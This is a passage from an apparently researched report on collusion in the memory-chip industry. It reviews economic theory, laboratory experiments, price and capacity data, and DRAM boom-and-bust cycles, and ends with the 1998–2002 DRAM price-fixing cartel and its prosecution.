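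Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, model firms that can foresee changes in demand. The gain from cheating is still greatest in a boom, but firms find it hardest to collude in a recession, when they have little future profit to lose. At the same level of demand, the price should therefore be lower when demand is falling than when it is rising. Independent firms that enter a slump with large stocks of unsold chips would produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone does not show collusion.

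The two theories conflict less than they seem to. *Collusion over the Business Cycle* shows that collusive prices may rise in booms if fast growth tends to continue and fall if it tends to reverse. Multi-year contracts with memory buyers make continued growth more believable. Restraint would then be easiest to sustain during the boom and most likely to break down once makers began to expect a slump, perhaps well before sales fell.

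*Tacit Collusion in the Presence of Cyclical Demand and Endogenous Capacity Levels* (Knittel and Lepore, 2006) shows that Haltiwanger and Harrington's price pattern reverses when firms choose their capacity and that capacity is expensive enough. For the same current demand, prices are then generally lower in the boom than in the recession. Memory factories are expensive, but nobody can tell from the price of a factory alone whether they are expensive enough to reverse the pattern. The US manufacturing study gave little support to price wars in either booms or recessions. The direction of prices over the cycle is therefore not a reliable test for collusion.

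### When factories are nearly full

A firm with no spare capacity cannot cheat by selling more. It also cannot punish a cheat by flooding the market.

*Capacity constraints, Mergers and Collusion* (Compte, Jenny and Rey, 2003) shows how these two effects combine when firms compete on price. Suppose 100 buyers each want one unit and will pay up to $1, and production costs nothing once a factory exists. If three equal firms hold the price at $1, each earns about $33.

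| Capacity of each firm | Cheat's one-off gain | Profit per period after collapse | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 units | none | $33 | none |
| 40 units | $6.70 | $20 | 0.333 |
| 60 units | $26.70 | $0 | 0.444 |
| 100 units | $66.70 | $0 | 0.667 |

If each firm can make 40 units, one that cheats can sell only 6.7 more. But its rivals can serve only 80 buyers, so even in a price war it can sell to the remaining 20 at the full price. As capacity grows, the temptation to cheat and the punishment for it at first increase in the same proportion, so the required discount factor stays at 0.333 until each firm can make 50 units. Beyond that, the punishment can't get any harsher, and more capacity only increases the temptation.

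In the first row, total capacity is below demand, so each firm charges the full $1 whatever it expects the others to do. The firms don't need to coordinate to keep the price high.

Uneven firm sizes make collusion harder when capacity is tight. If the firms have 52, 40 and 28 units of capacity, roughly in proportion to the DRAM revenue of Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, the required discount factor rises from 0.333 to 0.433. The largest firm has the most to gain from cheating, and the other two are too small to punish it fully.

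Tight capacity also weakens the rule that fewer firms collude more easily. Brock and Scheinkman (1985), in *Price Setting Supergames with Capacity Constraints*, held each firm's capacity fixed and found that adding a firm could raise or lower the best price a cartel could enforce. Another firm reduces everyone's share of the collusive profit, but its added capacity makes a price war more damaging. The exit of about eight DRAM makers may therefore have helped restraint less than the Cournot figures suggest, depending on what happened to their factories.

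### What talking adds

In the standard theory, firms have the same reasons to hold back whether or not they have talked, so the theory does little to help distinguish tacit coordination from an agreement. Laboratory experiments can help more because researchers control who talks.

Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, had 168 students play firms in markets of two, four, six or eight firms. In each period, every firm chose a price from 0 to 100, and the one with the lowest price won all 300 customers. Firms had no production costs, so competition should have driven the price to about zero. The same firms played together for at least 20 periods, and after that each period had a five-in-six chance of being followed by another. In most sessions, firms could not communicate in the first part of the experiment, but in the second part they could exchange typed messages for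 a minute before each decision.

| Firms | Average selling price without talk | Average selling price with talk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

Talking raised the price in all 24 markets, although nothing the students said was binding. Without talking, two firms could collude fairly well, but four or more hardly could. Four firms gained the most from talking, about 75 compared with 43 for two firms, but with only six markets of each size, the difference was borderline significant.

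Prices stayed higher even after communication ended. In six other four-firm markets that could communicate at first and then could not, the average price after communication stopped was 67, compared with 6 in markets that had never communicated. High prices years after a cartel ends may therefore result from the old agreement rather than a new one. But an hour in a laboratory is weak evidence about managers who took over a DRAM business two decades after its cartel.

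Neither this experiment nor its sequel included markets of three. The sequel, *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018), used firms that choose output, as in the Cournot example. Without talking, two firms again colluded more easily than four or six. When firms could talk, the number of firms made no significant difference, so talking helped larger groups more. In one earlier experiment that Fonseca and colleagues reviewed, three Cournot firms came close to a perfect monopoly when they could talk. In another, where firms set prices, public price announcements had only moderate effects, and only with two firms. Andres, an economist at the University of Potsdam, found that communication raised prices only if it was very explicit about how the cartel planned to behave.

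*Equilibrium Transition and Cartel Formation* (Hao, 2026) studies Chile's three biggest pharmacy chains, which had about 92% of retail sales in 2007, much like the big three's share of DRAM. After a price war ended that November, the chains made 42 failed attempts in about a month to raise the price of a medicine together. Salcobrand, the smallest chain, started 39 of them. The chains succeeded on 9 December, after drug suppliers had begun passing proposed prices and dates between them. Prices rose from below wholesale cost to 22–25% above it, and later to 43–48% above. Three firms with nearly the whole market and an obvious common interest had been unable to raise prices together just by watching each other's prices, though a month is short and they might eventually have learned to follow each other without help.

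High DRAM prices are weaker evidence of an agreement with three makers than they would have been with about eleven. Groups of eleven rarely collude without talking, so prices far above the non-cooperative benchmark would have been a good reason to suspect that the makers were communicating. With three, tacit coordination is a plausible alternative explanation. High prices are still some evidence of an agreement, since even three firms seem to gain a lot from talking. If CXMT grows into a full fourth competitor, tacit coordination should get harder and the makers would have more to gain from talking, so high prices should become stronger evidence of an agreement.

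### Measuring the incentive in real cartels

With enough data, economists can estimate whether a cartel's members had more to gain from staying in or from cheating. *Measuring the Incentive to Collude* (Igami and Sugaya, 2021) does this for the vitamin cartels that the Swiss drug company Roche organised in the 1990s. Members divided world sales by quota and met every three months to check each other's reported sales against trade statistics. Igami and Sugaya used estimates of demand, costs and outside supply to calculate what each member would gain by exceeding its quota for three months, and what it would lose if prices then returned to the Cournot level.

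Assuming an annual discount factor of about 0.8, cheating on the vitamin C cartel probably became worthwhile around 1995, when the cartel collapsed. Members of the vitamin A and E cartels still had good reason to cooperate when prosecutors ended those cartels in 1999. Vitamin C differed because demand growth had slowed and Chinese producers had expanded suddenly, with more than 20 entering by 1995. CXMT could have a similar effect in DRAM if it expands fast enough.

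A discount factor of 0.8 also makes delays in responding to rivals matter more. A dollar in three years is then worth only 51 cents, less than the 57 cents that the three-firm example requires. Memory makers that impatient would have to respond when a rival starts building a plant, because waiting until its chips reach the market would be too late.

The vitamin calculation covered firms already known to have an agreement. The same method could show that restraint among memory chip makers would be self-enforcing, but not whether they were holding back or how any restraint began.

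A cartel can increase investment. Until the 1980s, container shipping lines openly fixed freight rates and shared out cargo through groups called conferences, which many governments allowed. Otani (2023), in *Industry Dynamics with Cartels*, estimated that the conferences raised prices above marginal cost by 30–70% of the average freight rate. The profits encouraged new lines to enter and existing ones to build larger ships. In the model, each line's share of the cargo depended on its capacity, so lines with more capacity earned more of the cartel's profit. Without the conferences, customers would have been better off and the industry would have spent less on ships and entry.

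High investment therefore does not rule out price fixing by memory makers, though it would be evidence against a claim that they jointly held back capacity. Some cartels restrict capacity directly. CCLE (2026), a competition research centre at Stellenbosch University, gives as examples steelmakers that close blast furnaces and airlines that agree not to add seats. When firms close a factory or agree not to build one, supply stays low for years after they stop coordinating. An analyst who uses the price in those years as the competitive benchmark will underestimate what the cartel cost its customers.

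## Assembling the price, output and investment record, and what past cycles show

To judge whether memory makers are holding back supply, an analyst needs figures for prices, bit shipments, wafer starts, inventories, capital expenditure and equipment orders. Research firms sell most of these, and the rest are in the makers' quarterly reports. The figures should cover several cycles, because a doubling of prices or a 40% cut in investment is much less unusual in memory than in most industries.

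### Prices

The most widely quoted prices come from DRAMeXchange, a division of TrendForce. According to its *Price Information Center*, DRAMeXchange updates spot prices for standard DRAM chips three times a day, contract prices for PC and server memory monthly, and contract prices for phone memory quarterly. TechInsights' *Memory Pricing Report April 2026* (2026) is a monthly alternative that also covers HBM.

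Spot prices are the most up to date, but they cover little of the market. DRAMeXchange's *FAQ* estimates that makers sell only 5–10% of their output on the spot market, mainly to firms that mount the chips on circuit boards for PCs. Most of the quotes come from resales among brokers and distributors. In July 2019, after Japan restricted exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea, spot prices jumped while contract prices fell by more than 10%, according to I-Connect007's *Spot and Contract Prices Split Ways*. An analyst who relied on spot prices would have dated the end of that slump several months too early.

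Contract prices cover more of the market than spot prices. DRAMeXchange estimates them by surveying buyers and makers, and leaves out special deals with strategic customers. The long-term agreements of the big cloud companies probably count as special deals, so the published series may be a poor guide to what the largest buyers pay. Dividing a maker's revenue by the bits it shipped gives the average price it received, which is a useful check.

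That average changes with the mix of products. Suppose a maker sells 90 units of conventional DRAM at $4 and 10 units of HBM at $12, for an average of $4.80. If it moves to 80 and 20 units and neither price changes, the average rises by 17% to $5.60. A change in mix can also hide a real price increase. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* noted that increases in the average DRAM price, including HBM, had faded since 2024, although the spot price per bit began to rise sharply in May 2025. Tracking each product separately and combining the prices with fixed weights removes the effect of the mix.

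The analyst also has to decide what counts as a normal price change. DRAM usually gets cheaper, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Memory-Chip Prices Rebound a Little Bit After 80 Percent Drop* put the typical decline in the 1990s at 25–30% a year. At that rate, a price that stayed flat for two years would end up at about twice the trend. Prices of a single chip generation fall faster. The 4-megabit chip went from about $40 to $2 within four years, according to Lee (2015), *The Chicken Game and the Amplified Semiconductor Cycle*. More recently, SemiAnalysis found that costs per bit have been falling more slowly, so prices depend more on how much capacity makers add. A flat price is therefore less unusual now than in the 1990s.

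Historical data are expensive to obtain. DRAMeXchange lets paying members download five years of prices, which is little more than one cycle. Asmat used data from the research firm Gartner that go back to 1974. The Gartner data include each firm's quarterly shipments of each chip generation, but only one market price per generation, so they cannot show whether one firm undercut another.

### Output and inventories

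Makers usually report bit shipments as a percentage change, while research firms estimate totals from surveys. Dataquest's *DRAM Supply/Demand Quarterly Statistics* (1998) counted a chip under the brand that sold it, even if another company had made it. This avoids counting chips twice but hides who owned the factory, which matters when asking who restricted production.

Shipments also differ from production whenever inventories change:

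bits produced = bits shipped + change in inventory

Memory makers can increase shipments in a slump even while cutting production. Chip History's *The DRAM crash of 2008* explains that shipments often grow strongly in a slump because makers sell off inventory before it loses more value. For example, a maker that ships 110 units in a quarter while its inventory falls by 20 has produced only 90.

Growth in bits can look enormous in an ordinary year. American consumption of DRAM bits rose by 276% between 1995 and 1997, according to the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Dynamic Random Access Memory Semiconductors Of One Megabit And Above From Taiwan* (1998). The commission, which was investigating whether Taiwanese makers sold chips too cheaply, gave less weight to increases measured in bits than to similar increases in other products, because the number of bits depends on chip density and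 product mix.

Makers seldom publish their wafer starts, so most figures are estimates. A 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so a maker that switches to the larger size can start half as many wafers and still produce more. The size of an announced cut depends on its baseline. In late 2022, Micron cut wafer starts for both DRAM and NAND by about 20% from the level of its fiscal fourth quarter. According to the announcement on TechPowerUp, it still expected its NAND output in bits to grow in 2023, but expected its DRAM output to shrink. Some cuts are not announced. In an earlier slump, DRAMeXchange observed that makers were moving capacity from standard DRAM to specialty products instead of "officially cutting back".

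Analysts express inventories as the number of weeks the stock would last at the current rate of sales. A maker that holds 100 units and sells 10 a week has ten weeks of inventory. If its sales halve, it has twenty weeks, even though it has added no chips. TechInsights counted 31 weeks of memory inventory in the first quarter of 2023, and at least part of that figure reflects weak sales. If analysts measure stock by book value, an accounting write-down lowers the number of weeks even though the chips are still in the warehouse.

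Who holds the inventory also matters. Firms that assemble memory modules had 11–17 weeks of DRAM by the second quarter of 2024, according to TrendForce research published on TechPowerUp. A chipmaker's inventory can look healthy while its customers hold enough to stop buying for months.

### Investment and equipment orders

Few companies report capital expenditure by product. Micron's total covers DRAM, NAND and buildings, and Samsung's chip division also makes processors for other companies. Research firms publish estimates by product, but their categories may be too broad. For instance, CTIMES reported a forecast that DRAM and SRAM investment would rise 31% to $6.3 billion in 2003. SRAM is a different kind of memory, so the figure does not show how much of the increase was for DRAM.

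Planned spending also differs from actual spending. Micron initially planned to spend about $8 billion in fiscal 2023, but it spent $7.01 billion, according to Micron's *Increasing demand and disciplined supply improving industry outlook* (2023). Analysts should use the plans announced at the time to study what firms expected of each other, and actual spending to estimate future supply. Mixing the two can make it look as if a firm broke a commitment when it only revised its plan.

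Orders for chipmaking machines give an earlier sign, since a maker orders the machines before it can add wafers. Vaux reported in *DRAM spot prices are continuing to fall* that an index of equipment orders stood at a "cold" 44 degrees during the 2023 slump, with memory falling further. Such an index covers many companies, so it cannot show which held back. It also combines machines for extra wafers with machines that convert existing lines. Export controls can distort it further if Chinese makers buy early to avoid a ban.

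### The slump of 1985 and the agreement between governments

American shipments of personal computers rose fivefold between 1981 and 1984, then fell by 8% in 1985. Chipmakers had been expanding quickly, and *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (Irwin, 1996) reports that the market for memory chips shrank by 60%. Every American company that sold DRAM to other firms left the market except Texas Instruments and Micron. Japanese makers also suffered heavy losses, but Irwin thought their ties to large banks had probably helped them survive.

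Micron and other American chipmakers accused their Japanese rivals of dumping, which means selling abroad below a fair price. In 1986 the US and Japanese governments settled the dispute with the *Japan US Semiconductor Agreement*. The US Department of Commerce set a minimum price for each Japanese company every quarter, and exporters had to give Japan's trade ministry, MITI, their costs and export prices for each product. MITI then told the companies to produce less.

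MITI had no legal power to enforce these instructions, and some companies were slow to follow them. In April 1987 the United States imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods, partly because it thought Japan was not keeping the agreement. MITI had trouble getting the makers to cut output even with detailed figures from each company and pressure from two governments, so a private group of similar size would probably have found it harder.

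Chip prices more than doubled in a little over a year, according to Reason's *When the Chips Are Down*. The economist Kenneth Flamm estimated that this added over $100 to the price of a $600 computer. Defenders of the agreement, including one writing in Tech Monitor, denied that it had caused the shortage. Computer demand was recovering at the same time, so the price increase alone cannot settle the dispute. The production cuts are better evidence that the agreement contributed to the shortage.

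Irwin cites reports that Japanese makers earned $1.2 billion from 1-megabit DRAM in 1988. High prices also encouraged South Korean firms, which the agreement did not cover, to enter faster. The American firms that had left DRAM did not return, and a plan for a joint American producer failed. Computer makers organised against the price floors, and the governments dropped them in 1991.

A restraint arranged by governments would look much like a private cartel in market data, because in both cases members would produce less, prices would rise and outsiders would grow. An analyst needs the text of the agreement and MITI's instructions to tell them apart.

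### The glut of the mid-1990s

In the early 1990s, new versions of Windows increased the memory in a typical PC from 1–2 megabytes to 4–8, according to the investor newsletter UncoverAlpha. Memory chip makers responded by building many new factories, which were ready when growth in computer sales slowed.

The Christian Science Monitor reported that the wholesale price of a 16-megabit chip fell from $70 to $7 in about a year, then recovered to $12–14 in the autumn of 1996. *Prior DRAM cycles*, an anonymous history, gives spot prices of about $50–55 in early 1995 and under $10 at the end of 1996. Both put the decline at 80% or more, but taking the first price from one source and the last from the other would give a misleading answer.

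In early 1997 Samsung announced that it would cut DRAM production. Hyundai and LG, the other two big Korean makers, and Mitsubishi of Japan soon announced similar cuts. Spot prices rose sharply. Tech Monitor reported suspicions that the Korean government had organised the cuts, and speculation that Japanese makers were involved. It also reported that a 16-megabit chip cost $7–8 to make and had sold for less than $6, while new factories had created 15–20% excess capacity. Each maker therefore had a reason to cut production even without a pact.

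The announcements did not end the glut, whatever the reasons for them. Dataquest had expected the price of a 16-megabit chip to rise by 50–75%, but a year later it described 1997 as a year of large oversupply. Korean and Japanese firms were making fewer 16-megabit chips, while Micron and the Taiwanese makers were making more. The Korean and Japanese firms had also moved production to 64-megabit chips, which were also oversupplied. According to Chip History, the price per bit fell by at least half in both 1997 and 1998.

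Cutting output of an older product did not stabilise its price either. According to Dataquest, shipments of 4-megabit chips fell by 32% between the first and last quarters of 1997, but the average price fell by 17%. Buyers were moving to newer chips, so demand fell along with supply. Large output cuts in an old generation are therefore normal, and an analyst should compare them with how quickly customers are switching to newer chips.

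Investment took longer to adjust. In January 1998, about two years after prices collapsed, Dataquest expected supply and demand to nearly balance at the end of the year, but only if makers restrained their spending. Korean firms were reconsidering their plans because of the Asian financial crisis, while Taiwanese firms still had new factories due in 1999. Texas Instruments agreed to sell its memory business to Micron in June 1998. The DRAM cartel of 1998–2002 followed this period of excess capacity.

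### The capacity race of 2006–2008

DRAM was scarce in 2006. PC sales had grown faster than expected, especially in China, and Samsung had converted some DRAM production to NAND after DRAM prices fell in 2005. Makers also expected Windows Vista, due in January 2007, to at least double the memory in an average PC. In the last quarter of 2006 the Taiwanese maker Powerchip had an operating margin of 43%, compared with Samsung's 31%, and makers rushed to build factories for 12-inch wafers. Lee cites a report that Taiwan's financial sector provided $25 billion to Taiwanese DRAM companies.

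Vista did not raise demand enough. By April 2007 contract prices had fallen close to the makers' running costs, but most firms kept to their investment plans. Samsung produced 31% more DRAM in the second quarter of 2007 than a year earlier. Powerchip, Elpida of Japan and Hynix did not announce production cuts until September 2008, about 17 months after prices first neared running costs. By the last quarter of 2008, the price of one common chip had fallen 75%, from a high of $2.29 earlier in the year to $0.58.

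Reporters called this a "chicken game", in which each firm keeps going, hoping a rival will give up first. Lee explains that makers feared falling behind on cost. Moving to larger wafers and newer chip generations lowered each firm's cost per bit but also increased the number of bits the industry had to sell. The makers kept expanding after their prices had collapsed, which is strong evidence against effective restraint at the time.

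Overcapacity started the slump, and the financial crisis made it much worse. Prices were already close to running costs 17 months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Spot prices fell by 21% in the week after the failure, and the credit crisis left indebted makers unable to borrow. The timing therefore supports only part of the explanation in Chip History, which contrasts the crash with earlier slumps caused by oversupply and blames the financial crisis instead.

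The makers could not easily have predicted this. According to Chip History, an analyst at the research firm Gartner forecast in January 2007 that DRAM revenue would grow by 16.1% that year and 4.1% the next, with prices falling by about 30% a year, but prices fell by at least half in both years. The investments look less reckless when judged by the forecasts of the time than they do in hindsight.

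By March 2009 the makers were using only about two-thirds of their 12-inch DRAM wafer capacity, a figure calculated from the factory data in Lee's study.

| Factories | Capacity used, March 2009 |
|---|---|
| Samsung | 89% |
| Hynix | 71% |
| Micron | 100% |
| Elpida | 87% |
| Six Taiwanese companies combined | 39% |

The deepest cuts came from companies that were short of cash or had lost orders from their foreign partners. The cuts would have been more even if a cartel had shared the burden among its members. Low factory use alone is therefore weak evidence of collusion, and the distribution of the cuts is more informative.

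### How the industry shrank to three large makers

The German company Qimonda declared bankruptcy in January 2009, and its Taiwanese partners lost revenue as a result. Taiwan's government tried to merge the local makers into one company, but their owners could not agree, and most later left the industry.

Prices recovered in the second half of 2009, and the survivors soon started investing again. In May 2010 shares in Nanya fell by about 4% after Samsung announced record spending. Nanya's spokesman told the Taipei Times (2010) that a new factory would take one to two years to build and would not affect supply that year. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, reported the same year that Samsung and Hynix were already warning of oversupply.

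DRAM remained in oversupply from 2010 to 2012, this time mainly because makers had moved from 60-nanometre to 30-nanometre production, which put many more bits on each wafer, while PC sales weakened. New factories contributed less. Elpida had received public support in 2009 and spent heavily to keep up with Samsung. It filed for bankruptcy protection in February 2012 with $5.6 billion of debt, and Micron completed its purchase of the company in 2013.

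Bankruptcies explain only part of the consolidation. Asmat's data show that some firms also dropped out each time the industry moved to a new chip generation. A firm could keep selling its old chips for years without investing in the next ones. Its exit might then look sudden in annual market shares, although it had decided to leave much earlier.

Lee wrote in 2015 that the three survivors had been "cooperative in restraining their capacity", and predicted that the cycle would eventually vanish. His evidence was that prices had been stable since 2013 and the firms had expanded little. He presented no communications between the firms, so "cooperative" describes the outcome and does not establish an agreement. In Chip History's *Memory Gluts*, an analyst who had made similar predictions in 2000 and 2008 warned that having fewer makers would not prevent gluts caused by a change in demand.

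### Slumps with three large makers

Memory prices remained cyclical after the boom of 2016–2018. The contract price of a common 8-gigabit DDR4 chip fell 66%, from about $8.20 in September 2018 to $2.80 at the end of 2019. SK hynix cut its capital expenditure by about a quarter in 2019. The chip's price later fell 68%, from about $4.10 in September 2021 to $1.30 two years later. Both declines were almost as large as the 75% drop in 2008, although they took longer.

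Micron's revenue roughly halved between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2023, and it lost $5.8 billion. Its capital expenditure was $11.98 billion in fiscal 2022, according to its results on TechPowerUp, and fell by 41% the next year. These spending cuts began about a year after contract prices started to fall. Memory makers also cut production in 2022–2023. In September 2023, Micron reported that prices had turned and that some customers were buying extra memory while it was cheap (*Fiscal Q4 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks*, 2023).

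None of the three large makers left the market in either slump. In earlier slumps, failures removed capacity or transferred it to stronger owners, and the survivors could expect less competition afterwards. With three financially strong makers, more of the adjustment has to come from lower investment or production. Cuts by all three are therefore less surprising now than they would have been in 2007, when each maker could still hope to outlast a weaker rival. For the same reason, the slumps before 2013 are an imperfect guide to how three independent firms would behave.

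### NAND and the move to stacked cells

For many years NAND makers put more data on a wafer by shrinking flat memory cells. Eventually the cells became too small to hold enough electrons to store data reliably. Makers then began stacking cells in layers, a design called 3D NAND. Samsung started mass production of a 24-layer chip in 2013, and by 2022 the leading makers had chips with more than 200 layers.

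Extra layers increase the bits on a wafer but also require more processing, so the same factory can handle fewer wafers. Suppose a factory starts 100,000 wafers a month with 10 units of data on each. After converting to more layers, it starts 70,000 wafers with 25 units on each. Wafer starts have fallen by 30%, but bit output has risen by 75%. Conversion also interrupts production, so supply may drop for a while when several makers convert at once, even if they are competing hard.

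Interpreting DRAM output also requires NAND data. When Samsung switched DRAM lines to NAND in 2005, it had an agreement to supply Apple, which needed large quantities of flash memory for the iPod Nano. The switch contributed to the DRAM shortage a year later. An analyst with only DRAM data would have seen Samsung withdrawing supply, but not that it was moving to a more profitable product.

NAND has kept more makers than DRAM, and heavy losses have not been enough to push it towards DRAM's three-firm structure. Intel agreed in 2020 to sell its NAND business to SK hynix, but China's YMTC had entered by then. In the slump of 2022–2023, Micron's NAND revenue fell by 46% in a fiscal year because its price per bit roughly halved. The company's operating loss across all products reached 62% of revenue in one quarter, according to Micron's *Further reducing wafer starts to approach 30% in both DRAM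 and NAND*. Kioxia, which makes almost only NAND, lost about 244 billion yen in the year to March 2024. Its talks to merge with Western Digital's flash business, now SanDisk, collapsed in October 2023.

### An ordinary boom and bust

Some periods are unsuitable as a competitive baseline. Governments restrained supply after 1986, the DRAM makers ran a cartel in 1998–2002, and buyers have disputed the makers' conduct since 2016. The glut of the mid-1990s and the crash of 2007–2009 are better examples of competition, but they involved many more makers. The table includes both alongside the later slumps. The makers' conduct in those later slumps is disputed, but they still show how far prices and investment can fall.

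| Series | Ordinary boom | Ordinary bust |
|---|---|---|
| Price per bit | Stops falling or rises, sometimes for more than a year | Falls by two-thirds to nine-tenths within one to two years |
| Spot and contract prices | Spot price is usually above the contract price | Spot price is usually below the contract price |
| Bit shipments | Grow as fast as capacity and yields allow | May keep growing while makers sell off stock |
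| Factory use | Close to full | Uneven, with the deepest cuts at makers short of cash or orders |
| Inventories | Low at makers, though customers may be stocking up | High, partly because sales have slowed (31 weeks in early 2023) |
| Capital expenditure | Rises quickly, but new factories add supply one to several years later | Often keeps rising at first, then falls by a quarter to two-fifths in a year |
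| Number of makers | New firms enter or small ones expand | Weak firms fail or sell out if there are many makers, but three strong ones may all survive |

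## What a proven cartel looked like in the data, 1998–2002

From 1998 to 2002, the companies that made most of the world's DRAM secretly coordinated their prices. Four later pleaded guilty in the United States, and ten admitted their part to the European Commission. Their admissions establish who took part and roughly when, so economists can measure how the agreement affected prices and output.

### How the makers coordinated

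The cartel grew out of the excess capacity of the mid-1990s. In the spring of 1998, a vice-president of Hyundai Electronics America, part of the group that became Hynix, wrote an article proposing that all DRAM makers stop production for a limited time to stabilise prices, and warning that a "rogue player" could spoil the plan. This account comes from the *First Amended Complaint for Damages* that the City of Los Angeles and 97 other public bodies in California filed against the makers. The complaint also alleges that some makers began exchanging prices for particular customers that year. These details are allegations, although four of the companies described had already pleaded guilty to price fixing.

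Infineon, the German chipmaker, renegotiated its contract prices with each major computer company every two weeks. A chipmaker that knew its rivals' quotes before the next round could avoid undercutting them. Asmat, using records from later trials, found that mid-level managers told their sales staff to contact counterparts at rival firms when quoting prices to major computer companies. E-mails mention a shared spreadsheet of different firms' price targets.

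Senior executives discussed output and inventories. They seem to have met in small groups of two or more firms rather than through a trade association. Little evidence survives of what they said, but one e-mail describes an agreement to raise prices to $3 a chip "by stopping dumping". According to the City of Los Angeles, Micron's head of sales also discussed the "problem" of oversupply separately with the chief executives of Samsung and Infineon.

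The complaint counts at least 48 people at Samsung who had contact with competitors about prices, 19 each at Micron, Hynix and Elpida, and 12 at Infineon. The total is at least 117. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2010) described a network of contacts mostly between two companies at a time, so an investigator looking for one meeting of all the makers might have found nothing.

According to the Department of Justice's *Information* (2005), the formal charge against Samsung, the makers also exchanged data on sales to particular customers to check that everyone was keeping to the agreed prices. Asmat found no specific system of monitoring or punishment in the trial evidence and no recorded case of cheating. The two accounts are compatible, since firms can exchange sales figures without having agreed on a penalty. But the record doesn't show whether the threat of a price war deterred members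 from cheating, as the standard theory assumes.

The California public bodies also alleged that the makers hid the cause of high prices. Computer companies drew their memory from warehouses near their factories, which the makers supposedly restocked slowly to give the impression of a shortage. The makers also supposedly told customers that seasonal demand or limited output had raised prices. If so, a maker's own explanation of a shortage is unreliable until someone has checked it against factory and inventory data.

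### Three phases

Asmat divides the cartel into three phases, following a chronology by the economist Roger Noll.

| Phase | Dates | What the members did |
|---|---|---|
| First collusive phase | April 1999 – March 2001 | Cooperated to raise prices |
| "Kill Hynix" | April – November 2001 | Cut prices to drive Hynix out of the market |
| Last collusive phase | December 2001 – June 2002 | Cooperated again until US investigators sent subpoenas |

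The price war failed because state-owned banks rescued Hynix. Asmat treats those eight months as competitive, but the cartel members kept talking throughout. In September 2001, executives of two other members discussed whether Hynix would cut supply if it got new funding and other makers cut theirs too. The City of Los Angeles alleged that makers also met that autumn, and that an executive of the Taiwanese firm Mosel Vitelic reported a "basis for understanding" on trimming production.

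Prosecutors did not treat the price war as a break either, and charged a single conspiracy running from April 1999 to June 2002. They charged one Hynix employee with joining it around 1 April 2001 (Department of Justice, *Plea Agreement*) and an employee of a Hynix subsidiary with joining around 1 June 2001 (Department of Justice, second *Plea Agreement*), both during the price war. Fierce price cutting is therefore poor evidence that rivals have no agreement, because they may be fighting over one product or one victim while still cooperating elsewhere.

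Prices recovered quickly after the price war. The City of Los Angeles alleged that Infineon and other makers raised prices in early December 2001, after telling one another that they intended to. Its complaint quotes a report that contract prices climbed from less than $1 that month towards $4–5, even though demand was declining. Much of this fourfold increase probably came from the end of the price war rather than from the cartel. Firms trying to bankrupt a rival may set prices below the level ordinary competition would produce, so an analyst who used late 2001 as the competitive baseline would exaggerate the overcharge.

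### Guilty pleas, fines and prison terms

The US Department of Justice sent subpoenas in June 2002. AnandTech's *DRAM Price Fixing* reported that large American computer makers had complained to the department about memory prices. Micron agreed to cooperate in exchange for amnesty from criminal charges. Alfred Censullo, one of its regional sales managers, admitted withholding and altering documents that investigators had demanded, and served six months of home detention.

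Infineon pleaded guilty in 2004, and Hynix and Samsung did so in 2005. Elpida, a Japanese joint venture of NEC and Hitachi, agreed to plead guilty in January 2006. The European Commission fined a wider group of companies in 2010.

| Company | US fine | US sales affected | European fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | $300 million | $1.2 billion | €145.7 million |
| Hynix | $185 million | $839 million | €51.5 million |
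| Infineon | $160 million | – | €56.7 million |
| Elpida, NEC and Hitachi | $84 million | $425 million | €41.3 million |
| Toshiba | – | – | €17.6 million |
| Mitsubishi | – | – | €16.6 million |
| Nanya | – | – | €1.8 million |
| Micron | Amnesty | – | Immunity |

The Department of Justice's *Samsung Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $300 Million Criminal Fine* (2005) gives the fines for Samsung, Hynix and Infineon. Samsung's $300 million fine was then the second-largest criminal antitrust fine in American history. Four Infineon executives each paid $250,000 and spent four to six months in prison. According to the City of Los Angeles, four executives from Hynix, three from Samsung and one from Elpida also served time. By November 2006 prosecutors had charged four companies and 17 people and obtained more than $731 million in fines, according to the Department of Justice's *Elpida Memory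 Executive Agrees to Plead Guilty* (2006).

These fines do not measure how much the cartel overcharged. The Department of Justice's *United States and Elpida Memory, Inc.'s Joint Sentencing Memorandum* (2006) shows how Elpida's fine was calculated. The calculation started with 20% of the $425 million in affected sales, or $85 million. The 20% comes from the federal sentencing guidelines, not from a study of DRAM prices. Multipliers for Elpida's culpability then gave a range of $102–204 million, but prosecutors asked the court for a fine of $84 million because Elpida had cooperated. Elpida also agreed to plead guilty to rigging a bid to the server maker Sun Microsystems in March 2002.

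The European case also began with a confession. Micron applied for immunity on 29 August 2002, and the Commission carried out no inspections of its own, according to *Putting the Settlement Procedure into Practice* (Dekeyser, 2010), a presentation by the official in charge of settlements. All ten companies acknowledged liability in December 2009, in return for 10% off any fine. The Commission dated the cartel from 1 July 1998, nine months earlier than the American charges did. Nothing suggests that a statistical analysis of prices started either case.

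Buyers also sued, and by late 2007 makers had agreed to pay $326 million to customers who bought directly from them, AnandTech reported. Oregon and 32 other states filed their own case in 2006, which ended in a $173 million settlement (Oregon Department of Justice, *AG Kroger Announces $173 Million Antitrust Settlement*). Consumers cited the old convictions when they sued Samsung, SK hynix and Micron in June 2026 (Vickers, 2026, *US consumers allege Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron revived DRAM cartel*).

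### Falling prices and growing capacity

When Samsung pleaded guilty to fixing DRAM prices, the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2005) stated that the company had "substantially added DRAM capacity and expanded output" during the conspiracy. Such expansion would normally count as evidence against collusion. DRAM prices also fell sharply at times. The cartel members sometimes agreed on price increases and sometimes only tried to slow a decline, with varying success.

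A cartel that slows a price decline is hard to see on a chart. Suppose competition would have lowered the price of a chip from $10 to $6, and the cartel holds it at $7. Buyers pay 17% too much, but the chart shows a 30% fall. To detect the overcharge, an analyst has to estimate what the price would have been under competition.

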